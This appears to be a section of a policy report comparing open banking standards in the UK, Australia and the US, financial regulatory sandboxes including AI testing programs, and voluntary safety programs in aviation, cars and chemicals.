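The CMA designed the order for a project with an end date, and the order made nine banks pay for a standard that the whole market uses. UK Finance has called for the order to be revoked, arguing that it prevents Open Banking Limited from doing other work and makes the move to a permanent arrangement costly and complex. UK Finance has an interest in revocation because it represents the banks that pay, but the order was also a poor basis for developments that the CMA had not foreseen in 2017.

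The FCA is due to take over supervision of open banking from the CMA. It wants the industry to set up a permanent standards body, but it cannot order firms to do so until Parliament gives it new powers. In December 2025 the FCA told trade associations that two organizations, Open Banking Limited and the Smart Data Group, wanted to coordinate the work. Most of the industry preferred Open Banking Limited.

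The FCA then hired KPMG to run a formal comparison by an industry panel. KPMG's *Open Banking Future Entity Industry Evaluation Recommendation Report* (2026) gives Open Banking Limited 63.88 points out of 76 and its competitor 46.00. The panel scored Open Banking Limited higher in every category, mainly because it already ran the standard, the directory and the performance monitoring, though some panelists questioned its independence. The Electronic Money Association's *Joint industry letter on the Future Entity UK Open Banking* (2026) called the result "decisive, clear and unambiguous".

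White recommended in 2021 that the managers responsible for the failures should have no part in designing the successor. Open Banking Limited now has different leaders, so its selection does not contradict that advice. But an existing standards body has an advantage when the selection rewards experience of running the standard. The industry group steering the successor's design appointed Ez Britton as its independent chair in September 2026.

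The government promised in July 2026 to put the necessary legislation before Parliament by the end of the year. According to Open Banking Expo's *UK's new Payments Forward Plan to help firms plan ahead*, the legislation would let the FCA regulate the new body and allow the CMA order to end. Revoking the order before the FCA has its powers would leave the standard without legal backing.

### Australia

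Australia's Consumer Data Right, which Parliament created in 2019, gives customers a legal right to share their data with accredited companies. The government makes the rules, and a public Data Standards Body writes the technical standards with advice from industry. The four largest banks began sharing customer data in July 2020. Like the British standard, the Australian one uses FAPI, so the two differ mainly in who wrote them and what customers could do with them.

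Accenture's *Consumer Data Right Strategic Review* (2024) found that only 0.31% of Australian bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023, although banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the system since 2018. The Australian Banking Association, which commissioned the review, had an interest in lighter rules. But a separate review of compliance costs by Heidi Richards for the Australian Treasury also found that costs had far exceeded early estimates, and that the burden was greatest for smaller institutions. In August 2024 the government announced a "reset" to reduce costs and focus on the most useful services.

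The problem was probably only partly that a public body wrote the standards. The system began with access to data but not payments, which drove much of the recent growth in Britain. Parliament allowed for payments and other actions only in 2024, and the government still had to write the detailed rules. Companies also had to meet strict accreditation and consent requirements.

They could avoid these requirements by continuing to use screen scraping, which Australia had not banned. The official system was safer for the people who used it, but it could not raise the minimum level of safety while the cheaper and riskier method remained legal. Australia had a well-specified standard and strong legal duties for banks, but the typical customer of a data-sharing app was little safer.

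### The United States

In 2018, without an order from regulators, American banks, financial technology companies and data aggregators formed the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), a non-profit group, to write a common format for sharing account data. Aggregators are intermediaries, such as Plaid, that connect thousands of apps to thousands of banks. The FDX standard spread to tens of millions of accounts before any federal rule required it.

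Both sides had reasons to adopt the format. Banks wanted to stop outsiders from logging in with customers' passwords, and aggregators wanted connections that did not break whenever a bank redesigned its website. But nobody had to use it, and screen scraping continued, especially at smaller banks that had not built a suitable connection.

A 2010 law had given Americans a right to their financial data, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau completed the main rule in October 2024. It required all but the smallest banks to share a customer's data, without charge, with companies the customer had authorized, through a connection that did not use the customer's password. The bureau left the format to industry bodies that met its tests for openness and balanced membership. On January 8, 2025, it recognized FDX as the first of them. A bank that followed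 a recognized body's standard would have evidence, but not a guarantee, that it complied with the rule.

This resembled the British model, with a regulator setting the duties and an industry body supplying the technical detail. The arrangement lasted only a few months. A Kentucky bank and two banking associations had sued on the day the bureau issued the rule, arguing that the law gave customers a right to their own data but did not let the bureau require banks to hand it to other companies for free. Under new leadership, the bureau told the court in May 2025 that it agreed the rule was unlawful. In August it reopened the rule and asked for comments on data security, privacy, which companies could act for a customer and whether banks could charge for data.

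### Who pays for the data?

In July 2025 news organizations reported that JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had told aggregators it would start charging for access to customer data. The bank said that secure connections were expensive to run and that aggregators made huge numbers of requests, many of them not prompted by anything the customer had just done. Financial technology companies replied that the data belonged to customers and that the bank was taxing its competitors.

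Both arguments have some force. Free access gives an aggregator little reason to limit its requests. But a bank that sets the price is also setting a cost for companies that compete with it, the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described. Suppose a budgeting app has a million users, updates each account four times a day and pays a tenth of a cent per request. The annual bill is

1,000,000 × 4 × 365 × $0.001 = $1.46 million,

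or $1.46 per user. An app that earns $10 per user can pay this, but a free app that earns $1 cannot. The bank's own budgeting tool pays nothing for the same data. A regulator could allow a charge that covers the cost of a request and forbid one that exceeds it, though it would need to know the bank's costs.

JPMorgan reached an agreement with Plaid in September 2025 and by November had agreements with the aggregators behind more than 95% of the requests for its customers' data. On October 29 a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finished reconsidering it, and suspended the first compliance date, in June 2026, for the same period. The ban on charges was therefore unenforceable at the start of 2026, and banks and aggregators set prices by private contract. FDX's format was still widely used, but the CFPB's recognition of FDX had little effect without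 an enforceable rule.

Britain has a smaller version of the same dispute. Banks must provide basic access for free, but recurring payments to businesses, such as energy companies, go beyond what the order requires. A separate industry company, UK Payments Initiative, runs the scheme for these payments. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* lists uncertainty about pricing among the barriers for payment companies.

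### Did new companies gain?

The broadest evidence on competition comes from Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2025). They found that 49 countries had adopted open banking policies. They compared venture capital investment in financial technology companies before and after adoption with investment in countries without such policies. Investment rose by roughly half after adoption.

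Governments did not adopt these policies at random, and the comparison can't completely rule out that some acted because their financial technology industries were already growing. Investment is also an early sign of competition, and is weak evidence of whether customers later paid less. But Babina and colleagues also found more direct evidence about customers in detailed British data. Consumers used open banking to get financial advice and credit, and small companies formed new relationships with financial technology lenders.

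Their economic model shows why some customers could still lose. In the model, everyone benefits when people share data to get advice, but when people share it to get a loan, those who refuse may look riskier than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 borrowers are safe and cost a lender £20 each in expected losses, while the other 20 cost £120 each. A lender that cannot tell them apart has to charge each borrower £40 to cover its losses. If 70 safe borrowers share their data, they pay £20. The remaining 30 cost an average of about £87 each, so the ten safe borrowers who keep their data private pay more than twice as much as before.

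The order lowered one barrier for new British companies, because they could use the standard for free while the nine banks paid for it. This is the opposite of a standard whose compliance costs entrench large firms. However, the number of competitors does not seem to have risen steadily. Baker counted more than 300 providers in the directory in 2022, while TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026) mentions 145 authorized third parties, though the two counts probably cover different kinds of firms.

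Large intermediaries gained too. A small app would rather pay one aggregator than connect to hundreds of banks, so a few aggregators handle much of the traffic. Payments from bank accounts threaten the card networks, which have bought some of these companies. Mastercard acquired the American aggregator Finicity in 2020, and Visa acquired Tink, a Swedish one, in 2022. Visa had earlier agreed to buy Plaid for $5.3 billion but abandoned the deal in January 2021, after the US Justice Department sued, arguing that it would eliminate a future competitor.

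Who owns these companies matters less for safety. A token limits access equally well whether a start-up or Visa holds it, and whether or not the bank charges for the data. Price can still affect safety indirectly. If a small American app cannot afford the official connection and no rule prevents screen scraping, it has a reason to go back to asking customers for their passwords.

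## Regulatory sandboxes

Companies that use British open banking need authorization from the FCA, and a start-up may have to apply before anyone knows whether its product works. Since June 2016, the FCA has run a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms test new products with real or simulated customers under agreed limits. More than 50 countries now have such a scheme.

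In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator agrees the terms of each test with one firm. No committee writes a standard for the whole market, so a sandbox is not a standards group. But a test can show which safeguards work, and the regulator could then require them of all firms. The FCA's accounts of its sandbox contain few clear examples of this.

### How a trial works

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets five conditions. The product must be within the FCA's remit, new, and good for customers, and the firm must be ready to test it and need the sandbox to do so. A firm with its own FCA supervisor or a large compliance department is less likely to meet the last condition, so the criteria favor newcomers.

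FCA staff reject unsuitable applications within two or three weeks, and a panel of senior officials spends another 8 to 12 weeks reviewing the rest. Firms cannot appeal. By the end of 2023 the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applications, or 27%, according to FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142, or 10%. FCA's *Theme 4* attributes the lower rate to the larger number of applications and to firms using other kinds of support.

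A firm that needs authorization for its test receives a restricted authorization that covers only the agreed product and volume of business. Tests usually involve few customers and last about six months. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the regulator can also waive some of its own rules, or promise in a letter not to discipline the firm over the test. It cannot waive national law, and the letter does not limit what the firm owes its customers.

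Every firm must have an exit plan for closing the test with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depend on the product, and FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives several examples:

- One company promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value without interest. The FCA made the company hold extra capital so that it could afford the loans.
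- Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.
- One company's software sent customers automated financial advice, but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it.

After the test, the firm has three months to send the FCA a report on the results. A firm with restricted authorization then applies to remove the restrictions. In a Deloitte survey, firms broadly supported the sandbox but wanted more clarity about this last stage, according to FF News' *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms*.

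### From a trial to a general standard

Even if the adviser in the last example caught many serious mistakes, the FCA would need similar results from other companies, an estimate of the cost and a public consultation before requiring such a check of every firm. The sandbox was not designed to supply those results. Each firm tests a different product with different safeguards, and the FCA promises in *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* to keep proposals confidential, so competitors may never learn what worked.

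The 2017 review says that lessons from the sandbox feed into policymaking, but it names no rule that changed as a result. The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, published in April 2026, comes closer with the example of Amplifi, a company that uses AI to make financial documents clearer. Amplifi tested its product in the sandbox in 2022–23 and also contributed to an FCA consultation on targeted support, a form of help for investors that stops short of personal advice. The company may well have influenced the rules, but the FCA does not trace any particular requirement to the test.

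The FCA is now trying group tests, a more promising method. It has formed a group of sandbox firms to test stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency) before Britain's new cryptoasset rules take effect. It plans more group tests because they produce comparable evidence on how a proposed policy works in practice. If five firms test the same draft requirement, the regulator can see whether it prevents errors and whether the smallest firm can afford it.

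### Fundraising and survival

The best-known study of the British sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering it. The team's earlier VoxEU summary, *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, puts the increase at about $700,000 over two years. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%. If quarters are independent, the chance of raising money at least once in two years rises from about 40% to 54%.

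The study compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that entered later. Later entrants are a better comparison group than start-ups in general because they also passed the FCA's selection. But the FCA admits firms when they are ready to test a product, which may also be when they look for investors, so some of the increase could reflect timing rather than the sandbox.

Cornelli and colleagues argue that the sandbox reduced investors' uncertainty and firms' regulatory costs. The effect was largest for small and young firms, which investors know least about. After entering the sandbox, firms attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from abroad, who also tend to know less about a company. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, which makes sense if part of the benefit was that the FCA helped firms understand the rules.

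Fundraising does not measure safety. A product can attract investors because it is profitable, and it may be profitable because customers misunderstand it. Cornelli and colleagues found that sandbox firms survived longer and filed more patents, but these outcomes don't measure safety either. Raconteur reports that 80% of the firms in the first group were still operating, but doesn't compare them with similar firms outside the sandbox.

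*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports evidence that the sandbox also benefited firms or people who did not take part. This offers some reassurance about competition, but again not about safety.

### Harm to customers

The FCA's 2017 review says that every test followed the standard safeguards. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product. The review gives no figures for customers' losses, complaints or compensation, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards worked.

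A sandbox can produce better evidence than this. In one test, a large firm got customers' permission to share their transaction data with a small technology company, whose product identified money they could afford to save. Customers who used the product saved significantly more than similar customers in a control group. The FCA could measure harm the same way, by comparing errors or losses between the two groups.

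Even a careful test has trouble detecting rare harm if it has few customers. Suppose 500 people use an AI agent for six months and none of them loses money. The true rate of loss could still be as high as 0.6%, because at that rate a test of 500 people has about a 5% chance of finding no losses:

(1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 0.05

If the company then expands to a million customers, a 0.6% rate means 6,000 people lose money. A small test also cannot show what happens when criminals attack a popular product, or when thousands of agents react to the same news at once.

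### Objections to sandboxes

Hilary Allen, an American law professor and prominent critic of financial sandboxes, worries that regulators relax consumer protection to encourage innovation, which leaves customers to bear the risk of the experiment. The FCA's general answer is that its sandbox does not exempt firms from regulation. Firms still need authorization for regulated activities and must show that they can compensate customers if something goes wrong. By 2017, the FCA had used restricted authorization more than any other sandbox tool, including waivers. This answer is fairly good for Britain, but it depends on how strictly the FCA sets the restrictions, and it would not help in a country whose sandbox suspends the rules.

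Allen also warns of a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken protection to attract financial technology companies. The FCA does treat the sandbox partly as a way to compete. *Innovation Insights* says that Britain must earn its position as a financial center and lists support for the country's competitiveness among the FCA's priorities. The FCA's position is that rigorous testing makes innovation trustworthy. It rejects nine applications in ten, so it is selective, but this does not show that the tests it accepts are safe.

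Critics also charge that admission works as an official endorsement. The FCA tells firms to avoid "applications seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement" and says that its staff's informal views are not binding. But its 2017 review counted reassurance to investors among the sandbox's benefits, and Raconteur compares authorization by the FCA to "a golden ticket to the global market". The fundraising study also fits this charge, since foreign and first-time investors have the most reason to rely on a regulator's judgment. The FCA can discourage firms from advertising their admission as an endorsement, but it publishes the names of firms that are testing and cannot control what investors conclude.

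Endorsement matters for competition as well as safety. If two similar start-ups apply and only one gets in, the other may struggle to raise money for reasons unrelated to its product. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that regulators share more information. The FCA now publishes common questions from firms and the rules it pointed them to, which gives firms outside the sandbox a little of the same help.

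The sandbox has done more for newcomers than for established firms. In 2025, start-ups with fewer than ten employees made up 87% of applicants to the sandbox and a related advice service. But even in the sandbox, some early participants could not run their tests as planned because banks refused to give them accounts. Others could not meet the capital requirements for insurers and had to become intermediaries working with an established insurer.

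### Britain's AI tests

The FCA runs two further programs for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox gives early-stage firms data and AI tools for experiments. It received 132 applications and supported 23 firms. Companies that make regulatory compliance software submitted 38% of the applications.

AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use AI in the market. The FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI systems, help each participant decide how to evaluate its system, monitor it and manage the risks. The first group, announced in 2025, included NatWest, Santander, Monzo and Scottish Widows. Its members worked on financial advice, complaints handling and help for people in debt, among other uses. The second group, which has eight members and began in April 2026, included Barclays, UBS, Experian and Scottish Widows again. According to FCA (2026), their projects included payments by AI agents, identity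 checks and the detection of money laundering.

These participants are much larger than the typical sandbox start-up. It makes sense to test large banks' systems because they have more customers to protect. But if the FCA bases its view of good practice on what these firms do, it may come to expect testing teams and monitoring systems that a small company cannot afford.

In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. It drew on ordinary supervision, discussions with industry and both AI programs. The examples cover matters such as checking results for different groups of customers and preparing for disruptions. They introduce no new requirements, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). An FCA official said the same month that the regulator would not advocate changes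 to the law (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)).

The examples may still affect behavior, because firms already have legal duties to treat customers well and keep their services running. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision of AI and advises firms to prepare evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations. If supervisors use the examples to judge whether a firm has broken an existing rule, voluntary guidance could gradually become a minimum standard. It is too early to tell whether supervisors will use them this way.

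The FCA has promised to work with industry, other regulators and leading AI laboratories on a framework for agents that would cover how an agent proves its identity, what authority a customer has given it and who is responsible for its actions. It set no deadline. In November, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) described the FCA's expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The second round of AI Live Testing runs until the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA therefore published both October's examples and November's expectations before the full results of the tests.

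### Hong Kong's sandbox for banks

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, runs a sandbox for generative AI with the technology hub Cyberport. In the first round, ten banks and four technology companies tested 15 uses (Ren, *Hong Kong Monetary Authority picks second batch of banks, tech firms*). For the second, the HKMA chose 27 uses from more than 60 proposals, involving 20 banks and 14 technology companies (HKMA, 2025).

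The HKMA asked for projects that would improve risk management, fraud prevention or customer service. The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks* reports that, in the first round, 86% of users gave favorable ratings and banks found more than 70% of the AI-generated credit assessments useful for reference. These figures measure usefulness, but to judge safety, a supervisor would need to know how wrong the other assessments were and whether bank staff noticed.

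The HKMA published a report on the first round in October 2025, with guidance on preparing data, adjusting models, checking their output and monitoring them. In a circular, the HKMA (2025) encouraged all banks to read the report but did not require them to adopt anything. HKMA's *Arrangement for the Second Cohort of Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2025) lists further guidance "where appropriate" among the sandbox's aims. Sharing the lessons with every bank is better than keeping them within the group, but the least careful bank can still ignore them.

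A further round, announced in August 2026, covers AI agents and includes banks and other financial institutions. The Hong Kong government lists payments, insurance claims and customer sign-up among the processes to test. Participants will also examine how one AI system can supervise another. Singapore also plans a sandbox for agents and programmable money, which moves only when preset conditions are met.

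### The European Union's required sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries, but companies do not have to take part. The EU postponed the deadline from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027. Spain started early, selecting 12 AI systems for a trial in 2025 and later publishing non-binding guides to the Act.

Regulators in Britain and Hong Kong are using tests to decide what to expect of firms. The EU wrote its main requirements first, and its sandboxes help companies learn how to meet them. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens in the test, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

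The Act also makes the endorsement problem more explicit. At the end of a test, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance, and bodies that later assess the product must take it into account favorably. This could save a small company money, but it also gives the authority's judgment more weight, so a mistake in a small trial could help an unsafe product reach the whole market.

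Under the Act, sandbox trials can inform general rules because national authorities must report on their sandboxes each year. The reports must cover incidents and lessons learned and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act.

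## Safety groups outside finance: airlines, cars and chemical plants

Financial regulators publish little about whether sandbox tests harmed customers. Better figures exist for airlines, cars and chemical plants, because public authorities already count crashes, deaths and toxic emissions. All three industries have run large voluntary safety programs in the United States. The aviation regulator was a full member of the airlines' group. The road safety agency helped negotiate the carmakers' agreement but did not enforce it, and the chemical companies set up their program without a regulator.

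### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year and adopted the goal. Its members include airlines, aircraft makers, NASA, and pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions. Government and industry each supply one co-chair, and each member sends officials senior enough to commit their organization to specific actions.

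CAST has no power to order anyone to act. An FAA analyst who took part in its work describes its method in AeroSafety World (2007). The team began with crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, one of the biggest causes of death. Analysts took ten well-documented accidents, set out the chain of events in each, and listed what had gone wrong, including problems that were not identified in the official reports. They proposed 106 remedies and scored how well each would have worked. A second group then assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, quick and acceptable to the public, and whether it could avoid a lengthy regulatory process. This work led to eight projects, with plans that set out who would do what, by when and at what cost.

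A permanent measurement team ranks the projects and tracks their adoption. It gives each past accident a severity score and estimates how much a project would have reduced the risk of that accident. In simplified form, the calculation is

share of risk removed = sum of (severity × effectiveness × adoption) / sum of severity.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures an accident's severity in "full planeload equivalents", so an accident that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents in that period, equal to 13.9 full planeloads. In a simplified example with only two accidents, of severity 1.0 and 0.2, a new warning system has an 80% chance of preventing the worse one and no effect on the other. If airlines have fitted it to half their aircraft, it removes 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of a total of 1.2, or a third of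 the risk. Because the score depends on the share of aircraft fitted, a project that airlines agree to but never carry out scores zero.

Airlines also had a financial reason to cooperate. CAST estimated that accident risk cost $90 per flight and that its plan would reduce this to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. The plan would cost government and industry about $540 million over 13 years. But CAST rejected remedies that cost a lot for a small gain in safety, so its success is weak evidence about whether companies would volunteer for expensive ones.

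CAST's safety measures are voluntary, but the FAA has some influence over airlines that don't adopt them. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may inspect an airline more closely if it has not. Since March 2018, every scheduled US airline has also needed an FAA-accepted system for finding and managing its own risks.

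In return, the FAA generally does not punish airlines and their staff for honest mistakes they report. A shared database covers 99% of US airline operations, and members cannot share another member's sensitive data without permission. The database showed, for example, that ground-proximity alarms sometimes went off when the aircraft was in no danger, so pilots learned to distrust them. CAST developed two fixes, and reports of such alarms fell. Under plans for AI incident reporting, developers would similarly provide information in exchange for protection.

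### How much of the fall in airline deaths did CAST cause?

The FAA reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell 83% from 1998 to 2008, slightly more than the goal. It credits the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". AeroSafety World reports that CAST narrowly missed its target, with a 73% reduction by late 2007. That figure is CAST's own estimate of how much of the earlier risk its projects had removed, whereas the FAA's figure is the total fall.

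Flying was already getting safer. Werfelman (2024) reports a study that found the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight had fallen by about half each decade for fifty years. If the risk in 1998 was 100, that trend would have reduced it to about 50 by 2008. The actual figure was 17, about a third of that. CAST may explain much of the difference, but the comparison is rough. The long-term trend may not match the American one, and it includes some of CAST's own effect, since China and other countries adopted many of its measures.

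Chance matters too, because fatal crashes are rare. CAST began after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely even if nobody had changed anything. The ten-year period also ended just before February 2009, when a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people.

The effect of CAST's work is also hard to separate from the effect of the FAA's rules. Terrain warning systems, which CAST recommended, helped to nearly eliminate the type of crash it studied first. But the FAA also required them, with a 2005 deadline for existing airliners. CAST probably helped by directing effort to the right problems, and the rule made sure that reluctant airlines bought the equipment.

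A 2025 collision showed that collecting data is not enough. On January 29, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when airplanes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport. The FAA already had this data before the collision but had not moved the helicopter route.

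There is little sign that CAST protected large airlines from competitors. An association of regional airlines had a seat on it, and the measures did not depend on technology that one airline controlled. But none of these sources measures the cost to new airlines.

### The automatic braking agreement

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to fit it to nearly all their new cars and light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, negotiated the agreement together with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Automatic emergency braking reaches benchmark* (2024) says the target was at least 95%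 of vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds by the production year that ended in August 2023.

The carmakers reported their figures every year, and the results appeared under each company's name. The table draws on four IIHS announcements: *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target*, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*.

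| Production year ending in August | Carmakers that had met the target | Other carmakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | |
| 2019 | 4 | |
| 2020 | 10 | Three above 90%, five below 50% |
| 2021 | 12 | Stellantis at 43% |
| 2022 | 15 | Honda at 93%, Kia at 94% |
| 2023 | 20 | |

Ten companies finished three years early, which suggests that many would have fitted the brakes anyway. Sensors were getting cheaper, and IIHS rewarded the feature in its safety ratings. The slower companies are better evidence that the agreement mattered. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram vehicles, increased the share of its lighter vehicles with the brakes from 43% to more than 95% in a single year as the deadline approached. By 2023 it had equipped only 47% of its heavier vehicles, for which the deadline was 2025.

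The yearly reports were attestations, but they were fairly easy to check because a car either has automatic braking or does not. The agreement also did not obviously favor older companies. The equipment adds a cost to each car, which burdens a small producer less than a large fixed cost would. Tesla, then a fairly new carmaker, was one of the first two to finish.

IIHS research found that automatic braking combined with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by half. On that basis, IIHS expected the agreement to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. The effect of automatic braking is well supported, but the estimate also depends on how many cars would have had it without the agreement.

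### A low standard and a later rule

The agreement set a low performance level, and NHTSA described the equipment as "low-speed" braking. In the tests, a car approached a stationary vehicle at 12 and 25 miles per hour. It passed if the brakes reduced its speed by at least 10 miles per hour in one test, or by 5 in both. A car could therefore hit the vehicle at 15 miles per hour in the faster test and still pass. That is much better than hitting it at 25, since the car has only 36% of its original kinetic energy. The agreement did not require the brakes to detect pedestrians, although many carmakers added this.

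Safety campaigners had petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule in January 2016. The agency refused a year later, partly because the voluntary agreement was already in place. In 2021 Congress ordered it to write a rule, which it issued in April 2024. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. A crash at 62 miles per hour involves about six times as much energy as one at 25.

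As issued, the rule gives most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, so at the end of 2026 it does not yet apply to new cars. The carmakers' main trade association, which represents companies that had voluntarily promised weaker brakes, sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. It argued that the 62-mile-per-hour requirement was not practicable with existing technology.

NHTSA's 2016 estimate that the agreement would make the brakes standard three years sooner than regulation could looks optimistic in hindsight. The 2029 deadline for the current rule falls almost eight years after Congress ordered it. At that pace, a rule begun in March 2016 would have taken effect around the start of 2024, only a few months after the agreement's deadline. But that rule would probably have been weaker than the one NHTSA wrote in 2024, because the technology was less advanced. Without the agreement, millions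 of cars sold before the rule took effect would also have had no automatic brakes. The agreement raised the minimum level of safety, but it also gave NHTSA a reason to delay raising it further.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Members ratified it in October 1989.

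The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices, in areas such as pollution, plant safety and transport. The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the codes, but it never did in the program's first decade.

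King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examined whether the program reduced pollution, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. It could compare members with non-members because US law required these plants to report their toxic emissions.

Adding up pounds of emissions would have treated arsenic and rubbing alcohol as equally harmful. King and Lenox therefore divided the amount of each chemical by the smallest accidental spill that a company must report to the government:

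toxicity-weighted emissions = sum of (pounds emitted / reportable spill in pounds)

The limit is 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol and one pound for arsenic. A plant that emits 10,000 pounds of the alcohol and three pounds of arsenic scores 2 for the alcohol and 3 for the arsenic, for a total of 5. King and Lenox then compared each plant's score with the score expected for a plant of its size and type that year.

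Companies that joined were on average dirtier than others in the same line of business. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After joining, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes.

King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that controlled for permanent differences between companies. The gap was then no longer significant, partly because few companies joined or left the program during the period, and they called the evidence of a harmful effect weak. They were more confident that the program had not made members improve faster. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but most of the acceleration after 1990 came from non-members, whose yearly rate of improvement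 rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

Less damning explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, or they may have made the easiest improvements before 1990. Public attention to Responsible Care may also have put pressure on companies outside it. When the findings drew attention, an industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) did not rely on any of the explanations above, but said that the association had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added outside verification of security.

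### Pollution rose, but accidents fell

Later research dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used factors that made a company more likely to join but should not otherwise have affected a plant's pollution, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the program existed. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program, equal to about four years of improvement at the industry's average rate of 4% a year. The result is more damning than King and Lenox's, but it depends on the assumption that earlier membership affected pollution only through the program.

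The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reports that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even on the smaller estimate, the program avoided losses of $180 million a year.

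The difference probably arises because companies bear more of the harm from accidents than from routine emissions. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its workers and stops production, so a manager who learns a safer procedure from another member has good reason to use it. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbors. Airlines also have good reason to prevent accidents, since a crash destroys an aircraft and frightens away customers.

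### Outside certification

To strengthen its weak checks, the program required members from 2005 to obtain certification from an independent auditor. Andrew King had recommended such outside checks. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that more successful programs often used them, along with pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

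*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants and found that accidents did not become significantly less frequent or severe.

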